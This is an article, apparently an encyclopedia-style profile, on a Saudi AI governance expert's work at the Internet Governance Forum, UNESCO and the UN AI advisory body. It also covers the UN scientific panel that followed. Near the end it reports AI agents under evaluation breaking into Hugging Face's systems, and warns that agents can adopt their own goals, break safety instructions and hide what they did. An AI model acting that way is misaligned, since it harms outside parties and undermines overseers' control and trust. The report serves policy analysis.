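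A session on the forum's second day brought together legislators and Ivana Bartoletti of the technology services company Wipro, Basma Ammari of Meta and Fuad Siddiqui of the consultancy EY. According to the captions published as the Internet Governance Forum's *Researching at the frontier* (2024), Bartoletti advised parliaments not to rush into AI laws, since laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and liability already applied. Al-Abdulkarim responded by comparing three approaches. The EU had passed a single AI Act. China had started with separate laws and was trying to merge them. Canada, she thought, was following Bartoletti's advice by amending its existing laws. She wondered whether every country would end up with a single combined law.

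The comparison was useful but slightly inaccurate about Canada. The main Canadian proposal at the time, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, would have been a new law. It was part of a bill that would also have rewritten the privacy rules. The bill lapsed the following month.

She next asked Ammari whether regulation should follow principles or risks. A principles-based rule sets a general aim, such as fair treatment, and leaves companies to work out how to meet it. A risk-based law, such as the EU's, sorts uses of AI into classes and sets specific duties for each. Ammari preferred principles but thought the two went together. Al-Abdulkarim did not take a side, but remarked that the risk-based approach would be "very detailed" and that regulators argued about the choice constantly.

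Her remarks on risk were closer to a position of her own. She said in her introduction that not all risks fall into low and high categories, because some are geopolitical. When Bartoletti later told the legislators that each country must define its own risks, Al-Abdulkarim answered that a country that imports its technology also has to consider risks "that I didn't choose". This is a gap in Bartoletti's advice. A ministry can rank its own uses of a foreign model from safe to dangerous, but the ranking won't help much if the supplier withdraws the service or trained the model on very little Arabic.

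Near the end she asked EY to work with parliaments on tools that would summarise legislation and find gaps in it, much as she had proposed in Kyoto.

The other session, a day earlier on 16 December, dealt with transparency and explainability. Besides Alghamdi, the speakers included Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union, and Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Morocco's minister for digital transition. The Digital Watch transcript is the better record of this session, but the summary above it is unreliable and wrongly identifies Li Junhua, an under-secretary-general, as the head of the United Nations.

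Drawing on the other speakers' definitions, Al-Abdulkarim said that transparency applies throughout the life of an AI system, while explainability means giving reasons for a particular outcome. She said each context or application needs its own measures of both. This fits her research. ANGELIC's reasons are useful to a lawyer because they follow the structure of a particular area of law, but a patient or a bank customer would need a different kind of explanation.

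She also worried about explanations that are too detailed, saying that systems should avoid them "and then that will increase the trust". The transcript leaves her reason unclear. She may have meant that a shorter explanation earns more trust, or that a long, impressive one earns more than it deserves. The second concern is more interesting, given how fluent language models' explanations are. In her introduction she had asked whether the Turing test, which checks whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, needed a new version to test whether people could trust the machine, but nobody on the panel took up the question.

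Her exchanges with Alghamdi were friendly. She asked him how Saudi Arabia was promoting ethical AI, how it balanced governance with innovation, and what should happen in 2025 and beyond. She congratulated him on the first two answers, speaking of the efforts "that we are doing here in Saudi", and thanked him for the third. She did not ask how many agencies had failed to earn a badge or what happened to those that ignored the guidelines. A ceremonial session in front of foreign guests was a poor setting for such questions, and she may put them to SDAIA in the council.

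## Expert groups at UNESCO and the United Nations

In 2020 Al-Abdulkarim joined the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. She later advised legislators, at a panel in Kyoto, to start from its principles. Later that month, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed her to a second group, which advised on how countries should govern AI together.

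### The UNESCO Recommendation

UNESCO's member states decided in November 2019 that the organisation should write an international standard on AI ethics. In March 2020 its Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group to draft it. According to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the members were independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions, chosen for geographical balance. Azoulay seems to have invited the members directly, since IEEE RAS's *Member in the News* describes her invitation to Edson Prestes, a Brazilian member. The chair was Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a South African philosopher who later served with Al-Abdulkarim on the UN body.

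The experts worked online because of the pandemic and finished a first version in about six weeks. UNESCO then held a public consultation from June to August. It drew more than 800 online responses, about 1,000 participants in meetings and workshops, and over 50,000 comments, according to UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The experts had about a month to revise the text, so they are unlikely to have considered every comment themselves.

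Governments took over the draft in September 2020. Forty-eight member states sent written comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text early the next year. Experts nominated by governments then negotiated it in April and June 2021. They covered so little in April that they added 12 days of talks before the June session, during which they went through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs.

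Some of the changes affected explainability. The negotiators stopped describing access to information and being told about algorithmic processing as rights, but kept privacy as a right. They also kept a sentence saying that transparency may require developers to share code or datasets when they foresee serious threats to human rights. Singapore objected that the sentence did not specify who should receive the material, and that this could endanger privacy, intellectual property and security.

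All 193 member states adopted the Recommendation by acclamation in November 2021. It is not binding, so its effect depends on what each government does with it.

Al-Abdulkarim's own contribution is unknown. Her UN biography, in *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, mentions that she joined the group but does not link her to any particular passage or proposal. Her Internet Governance Forum and World Economic Forum profiles are similarly worded and add nothing. The 2020 draft does contain ideas close to her research. Its description of AI covers machine reasoning and knowledge representation as well as machine learning, so a hand-built program like ANGELIC would count as AI. She was well placed to argue for this broad description, but other members could have done so too, and the group issued its text collectively.

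### The UN advisory body

Guterres announced the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence on 26 October 2023, three years after he first proposed it. He asked it to analyse the international governance of AI and make recommendations. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, reported that the body's work would contribute to the Summit of the Future in September 2024 and the Global Digital Compact, an agreement between governments on digital technology.

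Anyone, including governments, could nominate candidates. The United Nations' public call, *Multistakeholder Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, allowed experts to nominate themselves until 31 August 2023. Guterres made the final choice, aiming for a balance of region, gender, age and expertise. It is unclear whether the Saudi government nominated Al-Abdulkarim. Her colleagues included ministers, academics, campaigners, and executives from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

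News reports give the body either 38 or 39 members, and either figure can be justified, depending on whether the secretary is counted. The United Nations' announcement, *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023), lists 39 people. The body's terms of reference provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary", which makes 39. The secretary was almost certainly Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy. His office housed the body's staff, and he is the only person listed without a country.

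### Personal or national representation

Saudi coverage treated the appointment as a seat for the country. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Selected as Member of UN AI Advisory Body* reported that Guterres had selected Saudi Arabia and that Al-Abdulkarim would "represent the Kingdom". The UN announcement lists her as an individual, with her Shura Council seat, university post and nationality.

Under the terms of reference, members of the body "will serve in their personal capacity," a condition the call for nominations had also set before Guterres chose anyone. Saudi Arabia therefore had no seat on the body, and Al-Abdulkarim is more accurately described as a Saudi member than as Saudi Arabia's representative.

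Al-Abdulkarim was not serving as a state's representative, who would normally act on instructions and speak for the government. Her name on the final report is therefore not evidence that Saudi Arabia accepted the recommendations, nor can readers infer from Saudi policy what she argued in meetings. Her name is also only weak evidence of her own opinions, because the members described the report as a "majority consensus" and did not expect one another to endorse every point.

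In practice, the separation may have been less clear. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia Participates in UN High-level AI Advisory Body Meeting*, citing the Saudi Press Agency, reported that a delegation from SDAIA took part alongside her in the first in-person meeting in New York. The body included both an appointed legislator and a serving minister, either of whom may find it hard to contradict their own government in such company.

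### From New York to Riyadh

The New York meeting covered AI adoption, misuse, and national and global governance. The body divided its work among five groups, on opportunities, risks, shared norms, international institutions, and ways to make countries' rules compatible. It is not known which group Al-Abdulkarim joined. The members also met in Geneva and Singapore and held more than 100 online discussions.

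Their interim report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), listed 15 tasks and estimated how long each would take to set up. Regular reviews of AI policies could start within 6 to 12 months, while enforcement, verification and an emergency response capacity would take more than three years. The members did not yet propose any particular institution to carry them out.

They presented this report to governments on 12 January 2024 and then held consultations. They received more than 250 written submissions, and over 500 experts took part in 18 sessions on subjects such as health, children and open-source software.

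One of more than 40 other consultations took place in Riyadh on 14 May 2024. SDAIA organised it with the advisory body and ICESCO, an organisation of Islamic countries for education, science and culture. According to a Saudi Press Agency report carried by Bawaba AI, experts from 53 countries discussed the interim report at SDAIA's headquarters, and the topics included gaps in education and skills. In his opening speech, SDAIA's president presented Saudi Arabia as an international model of responsible AI. One aim of the session was to raise the country's standing in data and AI, according to Leaders MENA's *SDAIA President*.

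Both accounts mention members of the advisory body without naming Al-Abdulkarim. She may well have attended a meeting in her own city, or helped to arrange it, but neither account shows that she did.

### The seven recommendations

The UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence published its final report in September 2024 under the same title, *Governing AI for Humanity*. Its main criticism was that most countries had no part in making international AI rules. The members looked at seven initiatives outside the UN, including the G20's AI principles and the declaration from the 2023 Bletchley summit. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Saudi Arabia was not among the 118 because it is a G20 member.

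The body made seven recommendations:

| Proposal | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Independent experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities and risks, quarterly digests on uses in development, and extra reports on new dangers. |
| Policy dialogue | Governments and others would meet twice a year to compare rules, discuss the panel's findings and, if they chose, report serious incidents. |
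| Standards exchange | Standards bodies, companies and civil society would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and look for gaps. |
| Capacity development network | Linked training centres would offer teaching, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs. |
| Global fund | Governments and companies would give money, computing time or data for countries that could not otherwise obtain them. |
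| Data framework | A UN agency would start work on common principles for training data, with model contracts for sharing it across borders. |
| AI office | A small team reporting to the Secretary-General would support the other six and coordinate UN agencies. |

The panel was meant to inform the dialogue, much as the UN's climate panel informs its climate conferences. The standards exchange addressed the lack of agreed definitions for words such as "fairness" and "transparency". The main international standards bodies still had none by June 2024, though they had issued 117 AI standards.

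The members had smaller models in mind for the fund, such as one that advises farmers in their own language. They did not promise poorer countries the computing power that even rich ones struggle to buy. The data framework would create no new legal rights, but would encourage arrangements such as data trusts, in which people pool their data and trustees decide who may use it, on terms the owners have set.

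The body made these proposals collectively, and no known record links any of them to Al-Abdulkarim. Two include sandboxes, which she had recommended in Kyoto, but this is weak evidence of her influence. The idea was already common, and the body mainly wanted sandboxes where developers could test their systems, while she described them as a way for regulators to improve draft laws.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

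Governments endorsed two of the seven proposals, a scientific panel and a dialogue, in the Global Digital Compact in September 2024. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel. It assesses evidence and publishes its findings, but it cannot inspect a company or order anyone to change a system.

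In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the Panel warned that governments need evidence to act, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science cannot currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

The Panel published its first single-subject brief on 21 September. It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel reported that developers had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions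 and hide what they have done. The Panel did not predict a severe loss of human control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments, companies, academics and civil society, with no power to impose rules. It first met in Geneva for two days from 6 July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). In November, the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urged the new co-chairs to use the Panel's work to structure the second meeting. The Dialogue met once in 2026, half as often as the advisory body had proposed.

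The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists neither Al-Abdulkarim nor any other Saudi national on the Scientific Panel. Nobody else from the advisory body is on the Panel either, so her absence shouldn't be read as a judgement on her work. It is unclear whether she attended the Geneva meeting or had a part in UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* (2026) announced for Riyadh from 14 to 17 September 2026.

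### The case for an enforcement agency

The main objection to the advisory body's approach is that nobody has to comply. A company can ignore the scientific panel, and a government can choose not to disclose an incident. The body had complained that existing AI governance often relied on voluntary compliance and that "practice belies rhetoric". Its terms of reference invited it to consider a new international agency, but it decided against recommending one.

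The members replied that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They preferred measures that the UN could realistically introduce within a year. They also doubted that the International Atomic Energy Agency was a good model, because nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide, and states control much of the material they require. None of this is reliably true of AI, whose most powerful capabilities are spread across companies and governments.

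This was a reasonable reply in 2024. An enforcement agency that major powers refused to join would have achieved little, while the two modest proposals that governments accepted were operating within two years. But the members also said their judgment would change if the risks became more acute, and they suggested possible thresholds, including the prospect of AI systems that people could not control or contain. After the Hugging Face incident, the Panel concluded that stopping those agents did not guarantee that humans could reliably control AI agents even now. By the advisory body's test, governments now have good reason to reconsider a stronger agency.
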